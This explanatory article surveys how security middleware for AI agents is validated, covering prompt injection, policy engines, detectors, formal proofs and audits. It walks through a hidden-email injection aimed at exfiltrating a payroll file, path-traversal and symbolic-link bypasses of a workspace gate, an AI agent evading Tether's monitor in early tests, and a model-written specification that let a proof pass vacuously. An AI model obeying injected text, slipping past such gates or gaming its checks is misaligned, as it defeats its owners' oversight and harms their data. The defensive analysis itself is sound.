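# How to validate security middleware for AI agents: proofs, testing, public attack and independent audit

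## What does security middleware do, and what has to be true for it to be trusted?

Security middleware for AI agents is software that sits between an agent and its tools and allows, blocks, changes or escalates the actions that the agent proposes. Meta and Amazon publish it, as do startups and individual engineers. Anyone who deploys it puts a lot of trust in it, because the agent may have access to a mailbox, a code repository or a bank account. To justify that trust, different developers offer mathematical proofs about the code, scores on test suites, reports by outside auditors, or a long history of use under attack.

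An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model reads a request, proposes an action, receives the result as text and continues until the task is complete. Each proposed action is a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a file path or the recipient of a message. The model only produces this text, and other software carries out the call, so the call can be checked before it runs.

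The main reason for a check is prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. The model receives its owner's request and the contents of a stranger's email in one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this weakness with SQL injection, in which attackers slip database commands into ordinary input fields. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which fix the structure of a command before any user input goes in. This works because a parser can use SQL's grammar to tell commands from data. English has no such grammar, so many developers have stopped trying to enforce the separation inside the model and now enforce it outside.

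Attackers already plant such text on public web pages. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* cites an April 2026 Google study that found injections ranging from pranks to attempted data theft, and a 32% rise in malicious attempts between November 2025 and February 2026.

### One action, from request to log

Suppose an owner asks an agent to summarize the morning's email. One message contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to attach payroll.xlsx to a new message and send it to an outside address. Reading the mailbox is a tool call, and the middleware correctly allows it, so the attacker's text enters the model's context with the rest of the email. The model then proposes a second call, to the tool that sends mail, with the outside address and the payroll file as arguments.

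What happens next depends on the middleware. IronCurtain, an open-source project by the security engineer Niels Provos, is a convenient example because he has described in detail how it works. He began it after OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, went viral, and in his post *IronCurtain* he calls it a research prototype. The project has since grown, and its site lists 128 Google tools alone, covering Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs and Sheets.

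In one of IronCurtain's two modes, the agent never contacts the mail server. Instead, it writes short programs that run in an isolated environment without files, network or environment variables and can only issue function calls. Each call goes to a separate trusted process that contains the policy engine, the part of the middleware that compares a proposed action with written rules and returns a decision.

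Provos explained the comparison to Help Net Security, whose article *IronCurtain* describes two phases. The engine first applies a few structural checks regardless of the owner's rules: it refuses any access to protected files, allows paths inside the agent's own sandbox and rejects unknown tools. Then it checks each argument of the call separately against the owner's rules and applies the most restrictive result. If the rule on file paths gives "allow" for payroll.xlsx but the rule on recipients gives "escalate" for an unfamiliar address, the engine escalates the whole call.

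The owner, who asked only for a summary, now sees a request to mail the payroll file to a stranger and refuses. An owner who has clicked through forty such requests that day may not refuse, so escalation depends on the owner's attention. The agent receives the refusal. Had the owner approved, the trusted process would have forwarded the call to the mail tool's server, which runs in its own sandbox. The agent never holds a password or token for the mailbox. Whether the owner approves or refuses, the process writes the decision to a log that the agent cannot edit.

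The middleware never recognized the email as an attack. The injection deceived the model, but the middleware stopped the consequence. Provos says explicitly that IronCurtain cannot prevent prompt injection and can only contain the damage.

### Fixed rules and trained detectors

A policy engine of this kind is deterministic, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same decision. Provos insists on this because a language model given the same prompt may block an action today and approve it tomorrow.

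Other middleware relies on detectors that are themselves models. Meta's LlamaFirewall is the best-documented open-source example. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a final layer of defense and reports that Meta uses it in production. One component, PromptGuard 2, is a small classifier that scans incoming text for phrasing typical of an attack. Another, AlignmentCheck, which the paper calls experimental, uses a larger model to read the agent's reasoning and flag any departure from the user's goal. With the payroll email, PromptGuard might discard the message before the agent acts on it. If it missed the hidden text, AlignmentCheck might halt the agent when its reasoning turned from summarizing to sending. Neither detection is guaranteed. In the paper's worked example, a travel agent reads a poisoned review site, and the theft fails as long as one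 of the two detectors triggers.

A detector's accuracy is therefore a rate. On Meta's private English test set, the larger version of PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, up from 21.2% for its predecessor. One attack in forty still got through, and an agent that reads a thousand harmless items would trigger about ten false alarms. However, detectors might catch attacks that fixed rules allow. For example, a rule that allows mail to colleagues will pass a malicious message to a colleague, but a detector that follows the agent's reasoning might flag the message because nobody asked for it.

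Real products mix fixed rules and model judgment. LlamaFirewall also includes CodeShield, which checks generated code against fixed patterns. IronCurtain enforces fixed rules, but a language model writes them. The owner writes a "constitution" in plain English, a model translates it into rules, and further automated steps generate test scenarios and compare the result with the original. IronCurtain also offers an optional auto-approver, a model that can approve a call when the owner's own words already cover it. Because a product's label reveals little about this mix, a deployer has to check whether each decision depends on a model's judgment at any point.

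### The reference monitor

The idea of a single checkpoint is much older than language models. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported to the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. He was concerned about malicious users who have legitimate accounts and can run their own programs. An agent manipulated by an injected email is in much the same position, because it has valid credentials but follows someone else's instructions.

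Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorized references. He set three requirements for whatever implements it:

- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
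- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

He applied these to a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the operating system ran with that check suspended and did work on the program's behalf, such as input and output, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system was counted as part of the monitor, the monitor ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

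Narisetty and colleagues apply the same requirements to agents and find them useful for naming failures. For instance, a side channel is a case of incomplete checking, and using a language model to write the policy makes the system harder to verify. By that standard, IronCurtain's engine does better than the translation step that feeds it.

### What a deployer relies on

Anyone who deploys agent middleware has to believe five claims. Three follow from Anderson's requirements, and the other two come from circumstances he did not have to consider.

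Every action must pass through the layer. Agents make this hard to guarantee because so many of them can run arbitrary commands. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of assessments by the company's red team, which attacks systems in order to test them. The exploitable agents typically shared a few faults, including tools that permit arbitrary code execution and a lack of control over outgoing network traffic. NVIDIA sells software for agents and so has an interest here, but the risk is easy to see. An agent with a command line and an open network connection does not need the mail tool to send out payroll.xlsx, because it can upload the file with one command that the policy engine never receives. IronCurtain's second mode, for agents that need a full command line, puts them in a container with no network and exactly two ways out, both through proxies. The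 claim that every action is checked then depends on the container software and the operating system as much as on IronCurtain.

For the middleware to be trusted, its code must follow the policy. Anderson wanted the mechanism to be small so that people could check that it does. A policy may correctly say that the agent can read only the project folder, while the code that compares paths mishandles "..", the notation for the folder above, and lets the agent read a payroll file outside the project.

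The policy must express what the owner wants. Anderson could leave this aside because an outside authority supplied the list of permissions and the military already had its clearances. The owner of an agent has to write the rules, and small differences in wording matter. In Provos's post, a constitution that permits "all local read and write git operations" (git manages versions of code) compiles into a rule that lets the agent merge branches without asking. The sample constitution on the project's site requires approval before any merge. If an owner used the first wording but wanted to approve merges, the engine would correctly enforce a rule the owner didn't want.

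Rules that are each right can also allow harm in combination. In an interview by Bart (2026), *'This action is fine, except after that one'*, Maurits Kaptein, co-founder of the startup Kyvvu, points out that an agent may have good reason to read customer data and to send email, but do harm by sending email right after reading the data. Kaptein has a stake in this argument because Kyvvu sells a product that evaluates the whole path of a task, but the argument is sound. In IronCurtain's published description, the engine judges the arguments of a call, and the description includes no way for an owner to set a rule such as "no outgoing mail after reading the payroll folder".

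For the layer to be trusted, nobody must be able to switch it off or alter it. An agent with write access to its own policy file could permit itself to send the payroll. IronCurtain's structural checks deny the agent any access to the constitution, the configuration and the audit logs, and its engine runs in a separate process. Kyvvu's library runs inside the agent's process, where it can see more of the task. This makes the condition harder to meet, because any code the agent manages to execute there would run in the same process as the check.

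A detector can be trusted only if it holds against an attacker who knows it is in use. Anderson's monitor compared a request with a list, so persuasive wording could not affect it, but a detector reads text that the attacker wrote. Narisetty and colleagues note that a guardrail model is also open to injection. The threat model they call standard assumes an attacker who knows which defense is in place and keeps rewriting the text until it passes, a method that has beaten many published detectors. The requirement applies to LlamaFirewall's classifiers and to IronCurtain's auto-approver, though Provos has tried to limit the auto-approver's exposure by showing it only the owner's prompt and a sanitized description of the action.

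### Proof against attack

People who build and sell these systems disagree about which evidence should carry the most weight.

In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean and now works at Amazon Web Services (AWS), says that testing samples a finite number of scenarios, while a proof in Lean "covers every possible execution simultaneously". AWS is an interested party because it sells an agent service whose policy language it has verified with Lean and funds Lean's development.

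*Proofs, Not Statistics*, from the small open-source project Raucle, makes the same case more bluntly. It dismisses the familiar sales line "tested against 10,000 attacks" as statistics over a sample, and illustrates the alternative with a payment tool that accepts amounts up to 1,000,000 and a policy that caps them at 100. Given both, a solver finds a transfer of 1,000,000 that fits the tool's format but breaks the policy, without a tester having to think of it. If the solver instead proves that no such transfer exists, the proof covers every transfer the format allows.

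"Tiger teams" of hired attackers had broken into every system they tried, but Anderson still considered their tests poor evidence that a system is secure. He wrote that when such a team fails, the only thing anyone can say is that the security of the system is unknown.

Sergey (2026), writing for Adversa AI, which sells red teaming, argues in *You have AI guardrails. Red teaming is how you know they’re working* that a defense untested by an adaptive adversary is "an assumption, not a security strategy". He adds that no security chief would skip penetration tests of a web application because the company had installed a firewall. Similarly, BABL AI, which sells audits, objects in *Runtime Guardrails Are Only as Good as They Are Effective* to a scheme that produces cryptographic proofs of benchmark results, because it certifies that the benchmark ran but leaves open whether the system behaves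 reliably in real use.

The deeper objection to proof is that it covers only the requirements someone thought to state. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, urges readers to be "extremely skeptical" of promises that proofs will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. The essay addresses more ambitious claims than those about middleware, including claims about drones and DNA synthesis machines, so its conclusion does not fully apply here, but one difficulty does. The discussion on the essay's LessWrong page describes a program that must not affect the world in unexpected ways, including through unknown flaws in somebody else's database server. A proof checker does not contain the code of every system the program might touch, and it is hard to see how anyone would even write the requirement down.

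Advocates of proof concede part of this. Raucle says that it verifies a declared interface, not that the agent is safe in general. Byron Cook, who founded the automated reasoning group at AWS, makes a stronger claim. He is most scared by silent gaps in a policy, where an agent has formal authority to do something its designers never intended, and he says that formal verification eliminates this risk. It does so only for the unintended actions that someone has described to the prover. Advocates of public attack have no full answer to Anderson either, because a month of failed break-ins does not rule out a flaw that nobody tried to exploit. *AI is making software harder to secure*, published by Runtime Verification, a company that sells proofs, adds that the old cycle of build, audit and patch assumed slow attackers, whereas AI tools now search a design for unstated assumptions in minutes.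 If that is right, one-off audits offer less protection, and any assumption left out of a proof is more dangerous.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "is it secure?" as one question. The table below matches each claim with the kinds of evidence that could bear on it. Formal verification is machine-checked proof that a program, or a model of it, meets a precise specification. Model checking automatically searches the states of a model, usually within stated bounds, for any that violate a property. Fuzzing runs a program on a large number of generated inputs. A static benchmark is a fixed set of test attacks, while an adaptive attack is designed for the particular defense being tested. An independent audit is a review of stated scope and length by people who did not build the software. A track record is the software's history of use, attacks, reported flaws and fixes.

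| Claim | Evidence that could bear on it |
|---|---|
| Every action passes through the layer | Model checking of the design; independent audit of the deployment; adaptive attacks that look for a way around; track record |
| The code follows the policy | Formal verification; fuzzing; independent audit of the code; track record of reported flaws |
| The policy expresses what the owner wants | Formal verification of stated properties of the policy; test scenarios; review by the owner or an auditor; logs of real decisions |
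| Nobody can switch the layer off or alter it | Formal verification or model checking of the isolation; independent audit of permissions and configuration; adaptive attacks on the host; track record |
| Any detector holds against an attacker who knows it | Static benchmarks; adaptive attacks; track record under real attack |

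## What does a formal proof establish about such a layer?

A formal proof can only establish that software meets its specification, the precise statement of what the software must do. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so a deployer does not have to trust the proof's author. Developers of agent middleware rely mainly on three techniques.

In a deductive proof, a person or a language model writes the argument in a language such as Lean or Dafny, and can use induction to cover inputs of any length. An SMT solver needs no written argument. The developer gives it a logical formula that combines the policy with the negation of the desired property, and the solver searches for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds are a counterexample, like the transfer of 1,000,000 in Raucle's demonstration. If it establishes that no such values exist, the property holds. A model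 checker explores every possible sequence of steps in a simplified description of the system and reports any that break the property. OpenClaw has published models for this kind of search. If the developer limits the search to, say, three files and six steps, finding no violation shows that the property holds only within those limits.

### Keeping writes inside /workspace

Suppose an owner wants an agent to write files only inside the folder /workspace. The simplest gate allows a write if the requested path begins with "/workspace/" and denies it otherwise. Its developer proves this theorem:

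> For every request r, if the gate allows r, then the path of r begins with "/workspace/".

The proof takes one line, because the code returns "allow" only after that test succeeds. Suppose the agent then asks to write to `/workspace/../home/owner/payroll.xlsx`. The path begins with "/workspace/", so the gate allows the request and the theorem holds. But the operating system follows the ".." up to the top of the disk and then goes into the owner's home folder, where the agent overwrites the payroll. The proof is correct, but it covers only how the path is spelled, and the owner cares about where the file ends up.

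To repair the specification, the developer defines a function, normalize, that reads a path one part at a time. It adds an ordinary name to the end of its result, ignores a "." and, on reaching a "..", removes the last name from the result if there is one. The theorem becomes:

> For every request r, if the gate allows r, then normalize(path of r) begins with "/workspace/", and the tool receives the normalized path.

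The developer now has to show that a normalized path never contains "..", whatever the input. The proof is by induction. The result starts empty, so it contains no "..". Each later step adds an ordinary name, removes a name or does nothing, so no step can introduce one. The malicious path normalizes to `/home/owner/payroll.xlsx`, and the gate refuses it. (The final slash in the test matters too. Without it, the gate would also admit `/workspace-old/`.)

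The repaired theorem does not cover symbolic links, which are entries on the disk that redirect to another location. If `/workspace/reports` is a link to `/home/owner`, then `/workspace/reports/payroll.xlsx` contains no "..", normalizes to itself and passes the check, so the write again reaches the payroll file. Stricter string checks cannot prevent this, because the destination depends on what is on the disk and the developer's model contains only strings.

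The developer could add the disk to the model and require that the path end inside /workspace after the system has followed every link. Timing would then matter, because an agent that can run commands might replace a folder with a link between the check and the write. Hard links are harder to catch, because a hard link is a second name for the same file and there is no redirection to follow. A model checker would quickly find the attack "create a link, then write through it", but only if the model included links.

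### Policy, engine and code

The theorem about /workspace concerns one policy. Developers also call middleware "formally verified" when they have proved something quite different, so it helps to ask which of these claims they mean:

- The policy has a stated property. For example, no combination of the owner's rules allows a write outside /workspace.
- The engine evaluates policies correctly. Whatever rules the owner writes, the decision matches the definition of the policy language.
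- The running code matches its model. The program in production gives the same answers as the simplified version that the proof is about.

None of these implies the others. AWS's work on Cedar, an open-source language for authorization policies, illustrates this by addressing each of the three with a different method.

A Cedar policy permits or forbids certain actions by certain users on certain resources, under stated conditions. The engine allows a request if at least one permit policy matches and no forbid policy does. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote a model of the engine in Lean and then proved seven properties of it. The model is 1,673 lines long, and the production code, written in Rust, is 15,693. Four of the properties describe decisions: a matching forbid policy always overrides any permit, the engine denies a request that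 no permit matches, every allowed request has a matching permit, and the order of the policies doesn't affect the decision. The other three are that the engine can skip irrelevant policies without changing the decision, that a policy accepted by Cedar's validator never causes a type error, and that every function terminates.

These are claims about the engine. While attempting the proofs, the team found four bugs, all in the validator. One could make the validator run forever, and the team thinks that bug would have been hard to find by testing.

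The proofs are about the Lean model and do not apply directly to the Rust program. The team considered proving properties of the Rust code itself, but the available tools could not handle much of Rust's standard library. It also considered deploying code generated from Lean, but that code would have been hard to debug and maintain. Instead, it used differential testing. A fuzzer generates a policy, some data and a request, runs both the Lean model and the Rust program on them, and reports any disagreement. Generating these inputs independently would mostly have tested the error handling, because a random policy tends to mention things that do not exist. The generator therefore first creates a schema, which defines the kinds of users and resources, and then generates a policy, data and a request to fit it. Each test target runs for six hours a day and usually processes millions of inputs.

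Comparing the Rust code with the Lean model exposed ten bugs. The team found another eleven by testing properties of the Rust code directly, for instance that printing a policy and reading it back yields the same policy. In total, the proofs found 4 bugs and the tests found 21. This doesn't make testing the better method, because the proofs concerned a small model and the tests ran on a much larger program. But if AWS had stopped at the proofs, those 21 bugs could have stayed in the product. Tests of the parser and the formatter, which have no Lean model, found eight of them. The parser is an important part of a gate because if it misreads a rule, even a fully verified engine will enforce the wrong one.

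Under Cedar's definition, the engine also ignores any policy that causes a type error during evaluation. If a forbid rule misspells an attribute, the engine may therefore allow a request that the rule should have blocked, even though all seven theorems still hold. A policy author can catch the misspelling by supplying a schema and running the validator.

Cedar's solver-based analysis can check whether a particular policy does what its author wants. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that presents the language, describes a compiler that turns policies into formulas. To check that a rewritten policy set is equivalent to the old one, the solver searches for a request that one allows and the other denies.

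Groups make this difficult. Without a rule against membership loops, a solver may return a false counterexample in which team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. A general rule against such loops would make the problem undecidable, so the solver might time out or return "unknown". Any one policy refers to only a finite number of users and groups, so Cedar's designers state the rule just for those. The analysis then always reaches an answer, and they proved on paper that the answer is right. These guarantees are possible only because the designers kept the language limited.

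AWS now uses Cedar for agents in a service called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. AWS's claim to have verified the service's policy language with Lean is about the engine. De Moura gave Computer Weekly a more ambitious example of a provable property, that an agent "cannot access data outside its authorised scope". That guarantee also requires a policy that defines the scope correctly and a deployment in which the agent has no other route to the data, and the proofs about Cedar don't establish either condition.

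### Checking the policy itself

In August 2026, Google released a tool that checks only policies. It uses the solver Z3 to check rules written in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions. The announcement, *Securing the agentic era* (2026), focuses on policies that AI agents write or rewrite, because an agent can fit a policy to the existing tests and still get other cases wrong.

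One of its examples is a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in production. An agent rewrites the rule more compactly but leaves out a pair of parentheses. Because "and" binds more tightly than "or", the new rule allows port 443 everywhere. The tool reports that the two versions differ and gives an input where they do, with production set to false and the port set to 443. In another example, an engineer assumes that every port is either above 1024 or at most 80, and the solver returns 81 as a counterexample.

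The tool can also check an invariant, a property that the author states separately from the rules. In Google's example, a request must never succeed without either approval or an administrator behind it. The solver finds that an early rule admits privileged workloads into production without requiring either. Because the solver compares the rules with the invariant, it can't detect a mistake that appears in both.

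Google's own description of its tool includes two limits on the "mathematical certainty across the infinite spectrum of inputs" that it promises. If a possible violation depends on a custom function that the tool cannot interpret, the tool reports "Inconclusive" and lets the build continue. Somebody has to read those results, because an inconclusive check is not evidence of safety. For nested data, such as lists within lists, the tool searches only to a depth that the user sets. The check also covers only the policy, not the program that later evaluates it.

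### Proving the boundary for any action

All of this concerns decisions about requests, but Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, try to prove something about the whole loop in which an agent acts. They make no assumptions about the AI, which they model as a function with no body that may return any value of the type Action, the list of things the surrounding software lets an agent do. The software must follow the policy for every such value, in any order, so the proof covers manipulated models as well as honest ones.

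They applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal agent framework, using four kinds of action. The policy allows reads only under a configured workspace folder, calls only to tools on an approved list, and steps only up to a fixed limit. The proof, in Dafny, compares two machines: an abstract one that follows the policy and a detailed one that represents the actual loop. Moon and Varshney have to show that:

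1. the two machines start in corresponding states;
2. whenever the detailed machine takes a step on action a, the abstract machine can take a matching step on the same a, and the two again end in corresponding states;
3. if the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the detailed step.

By induction, every run of the detailed machine obeys the policy, no matter which actions the AI chooses. The result therefore holds however capable or deceptive the AI is.

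A proof still depends on its trusted computing base, which is everything it assumes to be correct without proving it. For PocketFlow, this includes the policy, the Dafny verifier and compiler, and a small piece of code that passes the AI's output to the loop. The largest assumption, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, is that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified actions. If the agent can also open a file through an ordinary Python call, the theorem does not apply to that file. The questions about ".." and links also apply to their workspace rule, because the proof holds only for its own definition of "under the workspace folder".

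*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies on a similar assumption. Their system runs a solver on each action just before it happens, and they report that no attack succeeded in the scenarios they tried. But their threat model excludes attackers who bypass the monitor or tamper with the solver or the rules, so the security proof assumes two of the claims that a deployer most needs to check.

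Moon and Varshney also found that a proof can succeed without protecting anything. They had language models write most of the formal specification, and normally withheld the code from the model that wrote the safety property. When they gave that model the code for an agent that retrieves documents, it identified that the standard template had no suitable field for what the agent did and left the nearest field empty. A rule of the form "every recorded item is on the approved list" is true if nothing is recorded, so Dafny accepted the proof. The proof also passed three extra checks that the researchers had designed to catch weak specifications.

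The guarantee also depends on a narrow list of actions. If the list includes "run this shell command", the proof can establish whether the agent may use the shell, but little about what a command does once it runs.

### Tether, LeanGuard and NOMOS

Three systems from 2026 show how much guarantees described in similar language can differ. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) checks shell commands. It runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds back any network traffic. From this record it infers simple actions such as "copy" and "upload", which a policy engine written in Lean then evaluates. If the engine approves the actions, Tether makes the command's changes permanent; otherwise, it discards them.

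The engine also keeps a sensitivity label on every file. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the label moved with the data. Kaptein said a check on single actions would miss this kind of harmful sequence.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) deals with structured tool calls, such as a refund in a shop's order system. Its rules can depend on earlier events, for example by requiring that the customer has already confirmed this exact exchange. If the evidence for a rule is missing or malformed, LeanGuard denies the call, whereas Cedar would skip the faulty rule.

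*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) starts from a company's written policy. A language model extracts candidate rules from the policy, and a compiler "statically verifies" them before a deterministic gate enforces them. The verification consists of comparing names in each rule with the published descriptions of the tools, and *NOMOS* uses no prover or solver.

| System | Proved | Assumed | Measured |
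|---|---|---|---|
| Tether, by Sistla and colleagues | Properties of the engine, such as that no added rule can override a denial; seven invariants of one policy, for action sequences of any length | Operating system, tracing, network proxy and the inference of actions from the trace; Lean's checker, compiler and runtime | Blocked 344 of 344 attack runs in scope; stopped 4.7% of harmless runs |
| LeanGuard, by Sankar and colleagues | For every policy and history, the engine allows a call only if the formal definition of the policy does | Accurate data about the environment; no route around the monitor; a correct policy, which people reviewed by hand | Direct prompt-injection success fell from 57.9% to 5.9%; success on harmless tasks in the same benchmark fell from 53.1% to 12.5% |
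| NOMOS, by Yu and colleagues | Nothing in the mathematical sense; the compiler checks each rule for a list of known defects | That the extracted rule means what the written clause means; a correct vocabulary of conditions, which people prepare | Rule-breaking among state-changing calls fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for an airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for a shop |

Tether's perfect score covers only attacks in which every action runs in the foreground and Tether can trace and model it. The researchers also refined their policy by running it on benchmark traces, so the score probably overstates how well Tether works. They acknowledge that the inference of actions is unproved, and they test it in a way that resembles Cedar's differential testing. A generator invents a flow of data between files, carries it out with randomly chosen shell commands, and checks that Tether's decision matches the one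 it reaches on the known flow. The researchers also had an AI agent try to evade the monitor. It succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third, after the team had fixed gaps such as untracked hard links. The Lean proofs could not have revealed the hard-link gap, because they cover only what happens after Tether has inferred the actions.

On a customer-service benchmark, agents without LeanGuard made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and agents with it made none. The zero follows from the theorem, because a violation here means a call that LeanGuard's engine would deny. A separate AI judge that used the original written policy still flagged 6.5% of episodes when LeanGuard was active and told agents why it had refused a call, down from 9.7% without LeanGuard. Some of those flags were the judge's own errors, and others involved requirements that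 the proof doesn't cover because nobody had put them into the formal policy.

The drop in successful injections came from a different benchmark, in which the agents had no permission to write anything. A rule that strict would stop most attacks even in an unverified engine, and it is also why so many harmless tasks failed. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require writing, the success rate on harmless tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

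NOMOS shows how useful even simple checks can be when a language model writes the rules. The model turned an instruction to authenticate customers before doing anything else into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the tools that authenticate customers. Structural faults of this general kind affected 36.7% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13.2% for the shop.

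But the structural checks look at one rule at a time, so two rules can still block each other. They also cannot detect a rule that misstates the policy. In a trial on telecom policies, the instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. The rule passed every structural check, and Yu and colleagues caught it only by replaying old conversations, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. Deployers can use the "statically verified" label to filter out broken rules, but they should not treat it as a proof.

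### What no monitor can enforce

Some policies cannot be enforced by any gate, however well it is verified. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers a gate that must decide before each irreversible action and must never interfere with an agent that is obeying the policy. Building on a result Fred Schneider published in 2000, Ray proves that such a gate can enforce only safety policies. In a safety policy, every violation happens at a definite point and cannot be undone afterwards. Examples are "no writes outside /workspace" and "no outgoing mail after reading the payroll folder".

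"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety policy, because the confirmation may still arrive however long the gate has waited, so no violation ever becomes definite. If the gate lets the payment through, it cannot take the money back when no confirmation comes, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that was about to comply. A more powerful kind of monitor, the edit automaton, can hold the payment and release it with the confirmation, but only where a delay is acceptable. An owner can often get most of the benefit by restating the rule as a safety policy, such as "no second payment until someone has confirmed the first".

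A gate also needs enough memory to apply the policy. For a daily spending cap on each recipient, it has to keep one running total per recipient per day, and the totals only go up. Ray shows that an algorithm can still analyze policies of this sort. If policies can use even two counters that go down as well as up, no algorithm can decide in every case even whether a policy is trivial. Cedar's designers made the same trade-off between how much an owner can express in a policy language and how much can be checked automatically.

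These results assume that the gate can determine the facts its rules refer to. "The total is below 100" is easy to check, but "this message contains personal information" takes judgment, and the judge is usually a model that is sometimes wrong. For any given judge, the gate must block at least a certain number of harmless actions to keep missed violations below a chosen rate. No extra software around the judge can reduce that number without new information. Statistical methods can certify that a gate meets a target for missed violations, but sometimes the only way to meet it is to block everything. The certificate also assumes that future violations resemble the ones used for calibration, so an attacker can invalidate it by rewriting the text given to the judge.

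A monitor is also limited to watching a single run. Showing that a secret has no influence on what an agent publishes would require comparing that run with another in which the secret was different. To be safe, Tether treats any program that reads one file and then writes another as having copied data between them. A command that searches the whole disk for a word therefore counts as reading every secret on it, and Tether blocks the agent's later actions. Reads of sensitive files, mostly of this kind, accounted for 17 of Tether's 74 false alarms.

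This kind of caution does not help when the harm lies in the content of a permitted action. For example, an agent that writes a backdoor into a source file inside /workspace satisfies the workspace rule. Sistla and colleagues estimate that no formal monitor can handle 28.2% of the runs in one of their benchmarks and 22.1% in the other, because those runs require a person or a model to read and understand the content.

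## Why do bugs still turn up in verified software?

Verified middleware for agents is too new for anyone to know how often it fails. The best evidence comes from compression, cryptography, compilers and distributed systems, where outsiders have examined verified code the longest and found serious bugs in all four fields. Most of these bugs were beyond the verification boundary, which separates code covered by checked proofs from code that is not. Some were in the specifications themselves, and few were in code that a proof covered.

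### lean-zip

zlib is a widely used compression library. Ten AI agents wrote a version of it in Lean, called lean-zip, and proved it correct. In April 2026 a blogger tried to break it and described the attempt in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. One of lean-zip's main theorems amounts to this:

> For any data smaller than one gigabyte, compressing the data and then decompressing the result gives back the original.

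The theorem covers only files that lean-zip itself has compressed, but a program that opens downloads also has to handle files that an attacker has built by hand.

The blogger removed the theorems, specifications and documentation, because an AI agent that knew about the proofs might give up early. Then a Claude agent attacked the remaining code. It ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, with tools that detect reads and writes outside a program's own memory. It also wrote 48 malicious files modeled on known zlib vulnerabilities. After 105,823,818 executions, the agent had found four inputs that crashed the program, but no memory flaw in the verified code. The crashes revealed two bugs outside the verified code.

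One was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on to allocate memory and read files. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n, because it needs 24 for its own bookkeeping. A 64-bit machine represents sizes as whole numbers from 0 to 2^64 − 1, and a sum that goes past the top starts again at zero, like a car's odometer. If n is 2^64 − 1, then:

24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which wraps around to 23.

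So the runtime reserves only 23 bytes, but the program treats that space as 2^64 − 1 bytes long. When it reads the file into that space, it overwrites neighboring memory. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this if its header gives the size of its contents as the largest possible number.

The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads those headers. The parser passed the stated size to the runtime without comparing it with the length of the file, so a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip tool checks the size first. Nobody had proved anything about this parser. The blogger, who was testing the limits of the proofs, at first wrongly described the stripped-down program, parser included, as "purely the verified code".

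Lean's developers released a fix for the overflow on April 14, in version 4.29.1 (Lean, 2026) and in the older 4.28 series (Lean, 2026). The faulty request now produces an out-of-memory error, and new checks on other allocations turn any similar overflow into a crash. These changes protect memory, but lean-zip's parser still needs its own check on sizes because a crash is enough for a denial-of-service attack.

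The clean result for the verified code is impressive mainly as evidence of memory safety. The agent, which did not know about the proofs, credited Lean's type system with ruling out the kinds of flaw found in zlib for decades. Fuzzers that look for crashes and memory errors would not detect wrong data returned without crashing, so the experiment was a much weaker test of the compression theorem. The blogger also didn't run the same attack on an unverified zlib for comparison.

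### CompCert and three distributed systems

A much older study, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), did make that comparison. It tested ordinary compilers alongside CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of its central parts. The study's tool, Csmith, writes random C programs for differential testing, the method that AWS later used on Cedar. Several compilers compile the same program, and if one compiled version gives a different result from the rest, its compiler is probably wrong. Csmith has to avoid all 191 kinds of behavior that the C standard leaves undefined, because two correct compilers could disagree on them.

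Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 compiler bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. This included CompCert, whose wrong translations came from its unproved parts. But CompCert's middle end, the stage that optimizes a program, had none of the bugs they found in that stage of every other compiler. By early 2011, their testing tool, Csmith, could find no wrong translations in CompCert's development version after about six years of processor time, according to a passage of the study quoted in *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019). Because Csmith had found bugs in every other compiler, this is strong evidence that the proofs prevented bugs.

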